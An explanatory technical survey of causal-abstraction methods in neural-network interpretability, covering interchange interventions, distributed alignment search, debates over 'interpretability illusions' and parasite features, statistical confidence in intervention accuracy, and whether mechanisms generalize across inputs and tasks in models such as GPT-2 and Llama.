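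A small example shows why mixing blocks causes problems. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two binary variables, each in its own block. Replace them with $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. No information is lost, since $x_1 = y_1 \oplus y_2$, but reading $x_1$ now requires both new coordinates. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying the value of $y_2$ into $y_1$, so the value to write is no longer fixed.

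This suggests that unrestricted maps cause trouble more because they mix blocks than because they are non-linear. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof is an extreme case, since it writes a layer's entire state into every coordinate. A rule that allowed non-linear changes only within blocks would exclude that map but still permit complicated encodings of a single variable.

Applying such a rule would require knowing the blocks already. Some training methods are proven to recover each block as a whole without determining the coordinates within it, a property called block identifiability. Zaghw and colleagues used one such method to train eleven small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it) on synthetic data with known causes. Five reconstructed the data well enough to use. An edit to one concept in the first of these carried over to the other four with a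 normalized error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The autoencoders' design matched the way the data was generated, and no comparable guarantee is available for the layers of an ordinary language model.

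## Can an intervention create a causal link that the network does not use?

Even with a linear alignment map, an intervention can create a causal link that the network does not use. A swap along one direction can take information from one part of a layer and write it into another, even if the network never connects the two. The output then changes as the algorithm predicts, but through a path that the network does not use on ordinary inputs. Fresh test inputs may not reveal the problem, because both parts can behave the same way on them.

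Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output using three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The unit $h_1$ is causally disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant because it is zero on every input, though it would affect the output if it were nonzero. The network copies the input to the output only through $h_3$.

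Take a base of 1 and a source of 5. Swapping $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as it should. A swap along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, also changes the output to 5. The source differs from the base by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along $v$ is (2, 2, 0). The new state is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap moved information about the source from $h_1$ into $h_2$. Swapping $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1.

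Someone who thought the network stored its input along $v$ could wrongly predict the effects of further training. The weight on $h_2$ does not affect the network's answers when there is no intervention, so training could reduce it to zero and the network would still copy its input. The swap along $v$ would then have no effect.

### A direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the name task. Earlier circuit research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this signal to copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, and its 3,072 hidden units seemed to contribute almost nothing. DAS still found a direction among those units that shifted the model towards the wrong name.

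For comparison, they searched the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name (in log-odds) each swap removed, and what percentage of answers it changed. If a swap removed more than 100% of the preference, the model on average preferred the wrong name afterward.

| What was swapped | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
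|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP turns its 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on anything later. The DAS direction lay partly in those dimensions, and removing that part eliminated most of its effect. The residual stream has no such dimensions, so its "connected part" is the part that three of the later name-copying heads can read.

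These results came from sentences with new names, objects and wording, so overfitting doesn't explain them. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect. They expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, whether or not the MLP contributes to the task.

The same mechanism may explain why one method of editing facts in language models, which makes a small change to one MLP layer's weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these edits are nearly equivalent to moving activations along one direction, and that the effect almost vanishes without the disconnected part of that direction. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that damaging the layer would erase the fact.

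### The reply and the state of the dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accepted that such directions exist but denied that they are illusions. They argued that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects genuine directions. In the three-unit network, the genuine direction is $h_3$, or (0, 0, 1). Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap using that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. More generally, activations vary in many directions, and these can include directions that later layers ignore.

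The 20% figure depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that this makes the loss larger, but it restores the full effect, with an output of 5. Wu and colleagues' objection still applies in a different form, because the connected part of $v$ points the same way and also gives 5 after rescaling. With only one output, the test cannot distinguish the two directions. It can be informative in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

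Wu and colleagues also thought the effect in GPT-2 was too small to matter. In their replication, the best direction in the MLP reached an IIA of about 4%, against 70% in the residual stream, and they read the 4% as a failure to find any structure. But a swap can halve the model's preference without changing its answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components contribute to the signal, so three shifts of this size together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also objected that, in the experiments on facts, each direction was fitted and tested on the same pair of facts.

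The deeper disagreement is about which description of a network is right. The function $x - x + x$ copies its input, and one can say that either the first or the last term does the copying. Similarly, rotating the hidden layer of the three-unit network makes $v$ look like the genuine direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this. They reply that an MLP could contain two meaningful signals that cancel, but it would be surprising if every idle MLP did. They add that the result with random weights suggests a simpler explanation.

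The two sides have since moved closer. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024), which attributes illusions to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions. Neither side disputes the mathematics or the success of DAS in the residual stream. They now disagree mostly about whether "illusion" is a fair name.

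For generalization, what we call the direction matters less than what else it can be used to predict. If GPT-2 relied on the MLP to signal the name's position, swapping the whole MLP layer should also push the model towards the wrong name, but it pushed the model slightly the other way. Predictions based on the DAS direction about the effect of removing or retraining that MLP would probably be wrong, and swapping the whole layer is an easy way to check. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, since everything computed at a given word has to pass through it, and then checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

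### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of the problem that does not depend on dead dimensions. It requires two directions in a layer. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, such as the gender of a sentence's subject. Moving activations along a steering direction predictably changes the output, for example from a singular verb to a plural one. A parasite feature arises when an alignment map joins the two directions even though the network does not use the discriminative direction to control the steering direction.

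Their thought experiment starts with a language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly. They add one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot change the model's behaviour. Yet an interchange intervention can now make it look as though the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

An example with two coordinates shows how. The first coordinate is the inert gender neuron, and the second is the number direction, where a negative value produces "is" and a positive value produces "are". The base, "The man next to the counter", is at (−1, −0.5). The source, "The woman next to the counter", is at (+1, −0.5). The second coordinate is the same because both subjects are singular.

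| Swap from source to base | New state | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −0.5) | is |
| Gender coordinate | (+1, −0.5) | is |
| Number coordinate | (−1, −0.5) | is |
| Diagonal, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, +0.5) | are |

The source differs from the base by (2, 0). The component of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1), and adding it to the base gives (0, +0.5). The swap turns a difference in gender into a change in number, even though the gender neuron is connected to nothing.

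This works with a rotation because the two genders are far apart. If the gender values were −0.2 and +0.2, the diagonal swap would raise the number coordinate by only 0.2, to −0.3, and the verb would stay "is". No other rotation would do better. More general linear maps can amplify the difference, because their swaps have the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \langle r,\, h_s - h_b \rangle\, w,$$

where $r$ is the direction from which the swap reads and $w$ is the direction in which it writes. For a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same vector of length 1. For other invertible linear maps they can differ, as long as $\langle r, w \rangle = 1$, and $w$ can be long. With $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 3)$, the small gender difference of 0.4 adds 1.2 to the number coordinate, and the verb becomes "are".

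Sutter and colleagues prove that suitable linear maps exist whenever the two classes of input are far enough apart, and each is compact enough, relative to the distance that activations must move to change the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. For two inputs of the same class, however, they prove only that a swap leaves the output unchanged, which matches the algorithm only if the network already gives the algorithm's answer. In the gender example, copying "woman" into another sentence about a woman leaves the verb as "is", but the algorithm predicts "are".

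This parasite can therefore be detected from the network's ordinary behaviour. According to the algorithm, replacing "man" with "woman" in a prompt should change the verb, but running the new prompt shows that it doesn't. A parasite is harder to detect when the proposed algorithm gives all the right answers.

### Gender agreement and carrying the one

Sutter and colleagues tested the gender example on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. They applied a rotation, then a linear map on two coordinates, and swapped one of the two. They fitted this transformation to 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. The swaps strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs, most of all in layer 4, and were more consistent than swaps that used only a rotation.

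The combined map's extra flexibility did not always matter. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17 with the combined map and about 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the odds rose by a factor of about 12 with the combined map and about 13 with a rotation. A swap using a rotation can therefore have a sizeable effect even when the model plainly doesn't follow the algorithm being tested.

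The second task was two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of the sums right. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a one, and uses this to compute the tens digit. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find this variable. The combined map appeared to find it, most clearly in layer 20, and the swaps succeeded on 1,000 test items not used in the fitting.

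Several controls suggest that the map had created the link:

- **Removing the subspace.** Without the two coordinates that the map had found, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points.
- **Changing the predicted effect.** Sutter and colleagues fitted new maps in which the carry information was supposed to shift the answer by some other number from 1 to 9. Every one worked at least 96.6% of the time, although nothing in addition makes a carry worth 7.
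- **Mapping the plane.** They moved prompts to points all over the two-coordinate plane and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. In a control task, where the subject's number really does determine the verb, prompts already lay in the region that produced their own verb.

The second control is the most persuasive because, if the same procedure can attach the carry information to a shift of 7, its success with a shift of 10 is little evidence of how the model adds. The removal test is weaker evidence, since language models can compensate for missing parts and the drop was slightly larger than when random coordinates were removed. These results don't rule out a real carry variable, which the model might store non-linearly.

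The model's ordinary answers could not have exposed this problem, because the algorithm and the model agree on nearly every sum. But predictions about the model's errors could be wrong. Someone who trusted the alignment might expect a corrupted value in this subspace to explain sums that are wrong by ten, or might monitor the subspace to catch them. The removal test gives little reason to expect that the explanation would be right or that the monitoring would work.

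In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues used sentences that described food or entertainment as good or bad, such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". They fitted a map under which Llama would label sentences about entertainment positive and sentences about food negative. Swapping the topic information made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other, even with words that were not in the fitting data. The model should be judging sentiment by the adjectives, which the swap was not meant to change.

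Makelov and colleagues' test of removing the disconnected part may miss such cases. A model can use the gender direction for pronouns, so that direction is not dead, and it can use the number direction in ordinary sentences, so that direction is not dormant. The feature is parasitic because gender and number are causally unrelated in the task. Sutter and colleagues do not fully define "causally unrelated", but they propose two signs of it: the properties are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction does not affect the boundary that the other sets. The first sign clearly applies to gender and verb number but not to carrying and addition, so the conclusion about the carry variable depends on the controls.

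### States that ordinary inputs do not produce

Interchange interventions can put a network into states that no ordinary input produces, and its response to those states may reveal nothing about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such states divergent and argues that they are hard to avoid.

Suppose the ordinary states of a layer fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from its centre, even though both original states are on its edge. The paper proves that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every state that swapping coordinates can produce. It also found divergence from ordinary states in language models under all three kinds of intervention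 it measured, including DAS on the Alpaca price task.

Divergence is harmless if later computation ignores it. If a weight matrix $W$ sends a change $v$ to zero, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, and everything after that step stays the same. Divergence can also be harmless along a direction that later layers use. If they use only the sign of a variable, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect, even if 5 never occurs alongside the other activations. This divergence would undermine a claim about how the individual weights handle ordinary values, but not the claim that the sign controls the output.

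An intervention misleads when the state it creates activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on ordinary inputs. The paper gives an example with three ReLU units whose sum decides between two classes. A positive total means A, and zero means B. The third unit outputs zero on all ordinary inputs. To turn a B state into an A state, the experimenter adds the average difference between A states and B states. For one of the two B states, the total rises to 0.5 and the answer becomes A. But the first two units are at zero, so the intervention confirmed the hypothesis entirely through the third unit, which no ordinary A input uses.

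The damage can also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the altered state still gives A in most contexts, but it gives a third class, C, when a separate context signal is between 0.75 and 1. A signal that weak would never produce C in an ordinary run. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would wrongly expect A in this range too. Repeating the intervention in varied contexts could expose the error, though nobody can try every context. Checking whether the intervention activates units that are silent on ordinary inputs would catch it earlier.

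The proposed remedy is to penalize divergence while fitting the map. For each swap, the experimenter averages ordinary states that have the variable values the swap is meant to produce, then penalizes the swapped state for being far from that average. On the Alpaca task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In a small synthetic network, fitting with only a version of the penalty reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. Maps with less divergence also tended to work better on classes outside the fitting data, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in their accuracy on those classes. This is encouraging for generalization beyond the fitting data, but the networks were tiny and their relevant dimensions were known in advance. According to the paper, reducing divergence also does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

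Parasite features show why the choice of comparison matters. If the gender neuron is at zero for nouns without a gender, the swapped state (0, +0.5) is the normal state for "The keys next to the counter", so a check against all ordinary states would find nothing wrong. The penalty would instead compare the swapped state with the average state for sentences about a woman, (+1, −0.5), which still produces "is". Moving the swapped state towards that average would undo the change of verb, so the map could not satisfy both the penalty and the proposed algorithm.

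## Does one mechanism cover all the inputs of a task?

An experimenter can usually run only a sample of the possible interventions on a large model. Suppose the network's output matches the algorithm's for 950 of 1,000 random pairs of base and source inputs. The measured IIA is 95% with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 1000}$, or about 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 93.6% to 96.4%. This interval applies only to pairs drawn in the same way. If every prompt in the sample was short, the interval gives no information about long prompts. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, which fails if the 1,000 pairs are built from only 40 prompts, because many pairs then share a prompt.

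The interval is too narrow if the experimenter searched many locations and reported the best one. Suppose 30 locations all have a true IIA of 93%, and each is tested on its own sample of 1,000 pairs. The highest score will typically be about 94.6%, and the usual interval around it, 93.2% to 96.0%, excludes the true value. A simple correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of locations. With this correction for 30 locations, a best score of 950 matches in 1,000 pairs gives an interval of about 92.8% to 97.2%. Alternatively, the experimenter can choose the location using one sample and measure its IIA on another.

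Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, turns these precautions into a general procedure. The experimenter first states a distribution of inputs $D$ and a distribution of interventions $\Pi$, and IIA is then an average over both:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; i \sim \Pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{network and algorithm agree on } x \text{ under } i\}\big].$$

Ordinary intervals are valid only if the experimenter fixed the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the score after every hundred pairs and stops when it looks good tends to overstate it. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. The procedure also lets the experimenter test suspected failures more often, as long as the results are weighted to compensate. If one kind of intervention is tested five times as often as $\Pi$ specifies, each of its results gets a weight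 of one fifth.

One of Asiaee's experiments shows how much the choice of $\Pi$ matters. The high-level model was a simplified version of a network that reads handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. The networks were the same in both cases, so calling the simplified version "99% faithful" without specifying $\Pi$ would be misleading. Asiaee also points out that a precise estimate of IIA doesn't establish that the abstraction captures the causal structure of interest.

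*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that the BlackboxNLP workshop used as the basis for its 2025 shared task. Researchers fit their methods on training data and can check them on a public test set, but the leaderboard scores come from a private one. For the name task, the private set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test data. MIB also fixes which source input goes with each base input. This makes scores comparable, but a method could do well with those sources and badly with others. New names in familiar sentences are a fairly mild change, and other experiments have tested larger ones.

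### Alignments that hold on changed prompts

In the Alpaca experiments, Wu and colleagues fitted alignments on one set of prompts and tried them on others. Their extension of DAS, called Boundless DAS, sets the size of the subspace by placing two movable boundaries, $b_1$ and $b_2$, along the list of rotated coordinates. It swaps a fraction $m_k$ of coordinate $k$:

$$m_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k - b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - k}{\beta}\right).$$

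Here $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so $m_k$ is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. During fitting, $\beta$ shrinks until each coordinate is either swapped completely or left alone. Successful alignments needed only 5% to 10% of the coordinates for each variable. But the rotation contains 16.8 million numbers, so overfitting is a serious concern.

The table shows what happened when the prompts changed. Its last column compares the IIA at every layer and word position with the IIA at the same places in the original experiment.

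| Prompts | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest IIA | Correlation with original pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both price bounds | 85% | 0.86 | |
| Irrelevant text added at the start | 84% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Answers "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No" | 84% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Lower bound only, fitted on $5.49 to $8.49 and tested on $2.51 to $5.51 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The alignment persisted under all three changes. When the answers were "True" and "False", it worsened mainly in the last few layers at the final word, where the model turns its conclusion into a particular answer. One would expect this if the earlier layers held the result of the price check independently of the words used to report it.

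Wu and colleagues also fitted an alignment to an untrained network of the same size. Its IIA on the original prompts reached 69% at some locations, about the score from always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0% on all the changed prompts. The changed prompts therefore separated the real alignment from the accidental one much more clearly than the original prompts did.

The changes were still limited. Both price ranges in the last row are three dollars wide, and the main experiments used only ranges $2.50 to $7.50 wide because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside those limits. The highest IIA also comes from a search over many locations, although the high correlations make luck an unlikely explanation.

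A mechanism can also carry over to tasks that look quite different. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months in a circle, but it answers by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving six places around the circle. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

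The evidence comes from copying activations between tasks at layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months the rate was close to the model's ordinary accuracy. Copying from a question about months into a sum produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The model gave different numbers for sums of 9 and 21, even though both correspond to September.

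This mechanism helps explain the model's mistakes. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". Activations copied from month questions that it had answered incorrectly still produced the correct sum, such as 30 for this example, in 63% of interventions. In these cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month. A test of the final answer alone could not distinguish this error from a failure to add.

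These swaps used subspaces fitted on both tasks, so they don't show that an alignment fitted only on addition would work for questions about months. Another experiment comes closer. Llama represents a number $n$ partly by its position on several circles, $\big(\sin(2\pi n/T), \cos(2\pi n/T)\big)$, with periods $T$ such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 and 4 are at the same point. Feucht and colleagues found these circles using only ordinary sums, then changed the activations along them in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed to the predicted ones, but only when they scaled up the intervention tenfold.

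The study also identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that do most of that layer's addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, and they also mattered for prompts with new wording. The study covers only one model and questions that count forward, so it is unknown whether the same neurons handle questions that count backward, such as "four months before July".

### When the mechanism changes with the input

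A model sometimes answers correctly throughout a task but uses different mechanisms for different inputs. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model has to connect each person with the right food. Earlier work on short lists found that models do this by position. They work out that pie is in the second group, then retrieve the person from that group. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this with lists of up to 20 groups and found two other mechanisms.

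The experimenters designed their interventions so that each mechanism would produce a different answer. In one example, the base prompt is that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Ann is in the second group and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. The experimenters copy the activations at the last word from the source into the base, just before the model retrieves its answer.

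| Mechanism | What the copied activations specify | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The group that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |

The model uses the reflexive mechanism, even though it appears to have the answer already, because language models of this kind can only pass information forward through a text. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before "tea", so it cannot store at "Tim" the fact that Tim goes with tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", it needs another way to point back to Tim. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that the copied activations held a pointer and not the answer. When the source's answer did not appear in the base prompt, the model did not give it, but it did give it when they copied activations from one layer later.

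With 20 groups, the positional mechanism accounted for nearly all the model's behaviour at the start and end of the list, but only about 20% in the middle. There, the positional signal became vague and often pointed to a neighbouring group, and the other two mechanisms made up for it. The same pattern appeared in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

A list of two or three groups has almost no middle, so someone who tested the positional algorithm only on such lists could get a high IIA with a narrow confidence interval and still be wrong about how the model handles longer ones. This mistake wouldn't show in the model's answers, because all three mechanisms lead to the same answer on ordinary prompts. The mechanism does matter for predicting errors, because a vague positional signal should tend to make the model name someone from a nearby group.

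In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for such differences across four tasks and three models. They made several versions of each task, for example by using three people instead of two in the name task, or by changing active sentences to passive ones. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. A circuit's score was the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remained when only the circuit was working normally.

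In 43 of 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one version's circuit worked on the other, and in 7 pairs neither did. Two versions may still share a mechanism when transfer works in only one direction, because the simpler version may need only part of what the harder one uses. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three.

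Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals are a poor guide to tasks in general. Position mattered again in that task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first item scored 0.93 on prompts about the first item but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. By contrast, in a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

A more varied sample does not solve the problem by itself. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and entity binding prompts in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the separate circuits for each task. But the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The single circuit was mostly a combination of the two separate ones, which could not be inferred from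 its high score. Detecting several mechanisms requires fitting a circuit on one kind of input and testing it on another.

### Different circuits can share a mechanism

Two circuits can also differ even when the model is doing the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. They varied only how common the symbols were in the model's training data. They searched for a circuit three times in each of five conditions for each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

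The models seem to use largely the same mechanism for rare and common symbols, although the circuits found for each had different connections. Connections found for one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between rare and common symbols also showed that their internal representations were interchangeable. Even repeated searches with symbols of the same frequency found different circuits, probably because a network often has several routes that can do the same job, and small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps.

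To check that their method could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue. The method detected the difference in six models where separate experiments had confirmed that the rules used different components. It could still have missed very small effects in the copying task, or specialization within a component.

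These findings are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues. The repeated-sequence task, whose circuits always transferred, is also a copying task, and the versions that failed to transfer differed in more than word frequency. Both papers also suggest that comparing connections is a poor way to count mechanisms. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, overlap (shared connections as a proportion of all connections in either circuit) did not distinguish pairs that transferred in both directions from pairs that transferred in only one, with medians of 0.54 and 0.55. The median for pairs that did not transfer was 0.45.

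Whether two circuits count as one mechanism depends on how detailed the high-level model is. Suppose a network compares letters with one set of units and faces with another, and both sets write "same" or "different" to a single location that later layers read. The high-level model is an equality algorithm that represents only the result of the comparison, so it doesn't distinguish the two circuits. To test whether the algorithm covers both cases, we can copy the result from a letter problem into a face problem. If the answer changes as predicted, the network has one mechanism at this level of detail and two at a finer level.

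The right level of description depends on what we want to predict. The coarse description is enough to predict how the network will use the result of a comparison, but not what will happen if someone damages the units that compare faces. Similarly, "find the matching group and return its other member" describes entity binding at every position in the list, but it does not explain why middle positions are harder.

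### Dividing the inputs into groups

When an algorithm fits only some inputs, researchers can try to find out which ones. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues treated each input as a point in a graph and connected two inputs if interventions between them worked in both directions. They then looked for the largest group in which every input was connected to every other. This standard is strict because one failed intervention between two inputs keeps them out of the same group.

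Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, relaxed it and added a way to classify new inputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for the proposed algorithm, for example with DAS.
3. Look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

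They applied this to the positional algorithm for entity binding, using lists of ten groups. Across all inputs, only 24% of pairs were connected. The method put most questions about the first three groups and the last one together, and left out most questions about groups four to nine. It therefore separated out the middle groups, where the algorithm is weak, even though nobody had specified position as a factor. On new inputs, a classifier given only the position of the group in question selected a set with an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used the model's internal features selected a set with an IIA of 98%.

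The classifier was tested on new lists of the same kind, but its rule may not apply to longer ones. The positional mechanism works well for the tenth group in a list of ten because that group is last. In a list of 20, the tenth group would be in the middle, where the mechanism is weak. A rule such as "the first three groups and the tenth" would then predict incorrectly, while "near the start or the end" might still be right.

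A high IIA within a group can also be trivial. Li and colleagues tried to isolate the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, but it rose to about 98% within groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. If both cities in a pair are English-speaking, the algorithm predicts that the swap will leave the answer as "English", so an intervention that did nothing would pass the test. Li and colleagues therefore treat these groups as evidence that the alignment failed to capture language in general.

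Groups are most useful when they suggest a better algorithm. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to compute $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, which is true if $o_1$ and $o_2$ are both true or if $o_3$ is. They found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. In the group where it worked best, $o_1$ and $o_2$ were never both true, so the final answer always equaled $o_3$. This suggested that the location held only $o_3$ and that the algorithm needed a separate variable for $o_1 \wedge o_2$. Repeating the procedure recovered the whole formula and gave evidence against the alternative $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$, which has the same answers but different intermediate steps.

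Rai and colleagues also proposed grouping inputs by which connections contribute most to each answer. This kept the two versions of a task largely separate in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, the grouping did not consistently produce more informative circuits than a random division did, so the method mainly detects large differences.

### Combining several algorithms

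Another option is to give each group of inputs its own algorithm. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the task of adding three numbers, $x + y + z$. A hypothetical network might add $x$ and $y$ first when $x$ is at most 3, add $y$ and $z$ first when $x$ is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once when $x$ is larger. The combined model is

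$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} P_{xy} + z & \text{if } x \le 3 \\ x + P_{yz} & \text{if } 3 < x \le 6 \\ P_{xyz} & \text{if } x > 6, \end{cases}$$

where each $P$ is the stored sum of the numbers in its subscript.

An algorithm's accuracy trades off against how much it specifies about the network's computation. An algorithm that adds everything in one step specifies no intermediate sums, so it fits any network that solves the task. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs assigned to algorithms more informative than this one. They set a minimum interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), then repeatedly choose the algorithm that can cover the most remaining inputs while meeting that minimum.

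They tested this on two versions of GPT-2 Small, one trained to add and the other to evaluate logical expressions. The logic task has 64 possible inputs. With a required IIA of 100%, single algorithms covered at most about half of them, while two of the combined models covered 75% and 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, single algorithms covered every input, so combining them could not increase coverage.

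Dividing the inputs should improve the fit somewhat, since it gives the combined model more freedom to match the results. The method also checks only swaps between inputs in the same group. A more serious problem for projecting the findings to new inputs is that the division comes from the interventions themselves. Even if we know which algorithm fits each of 64 inputs, we can't determine which would fit a new one without a rule that assigns inputs to algorithms.

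The combined model for entity binding has such a rule. Gur-Arieh and colleagues let all three mechanisms contribute to every answer, with strengths that depend on position. If the mechanisms point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score for answering with the item from group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\mathrm{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\mathrm{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\mathrm{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

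The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so the positional mechanism also gives some support to neighbouring groups. Its width $\sigma$ is greatest in the middle of the list. The other two terms each support a single group. On combinations of positions not used for fitting, the model's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the real ones, where 1 means identical. The positional algorithm alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by giving every group the same probability.

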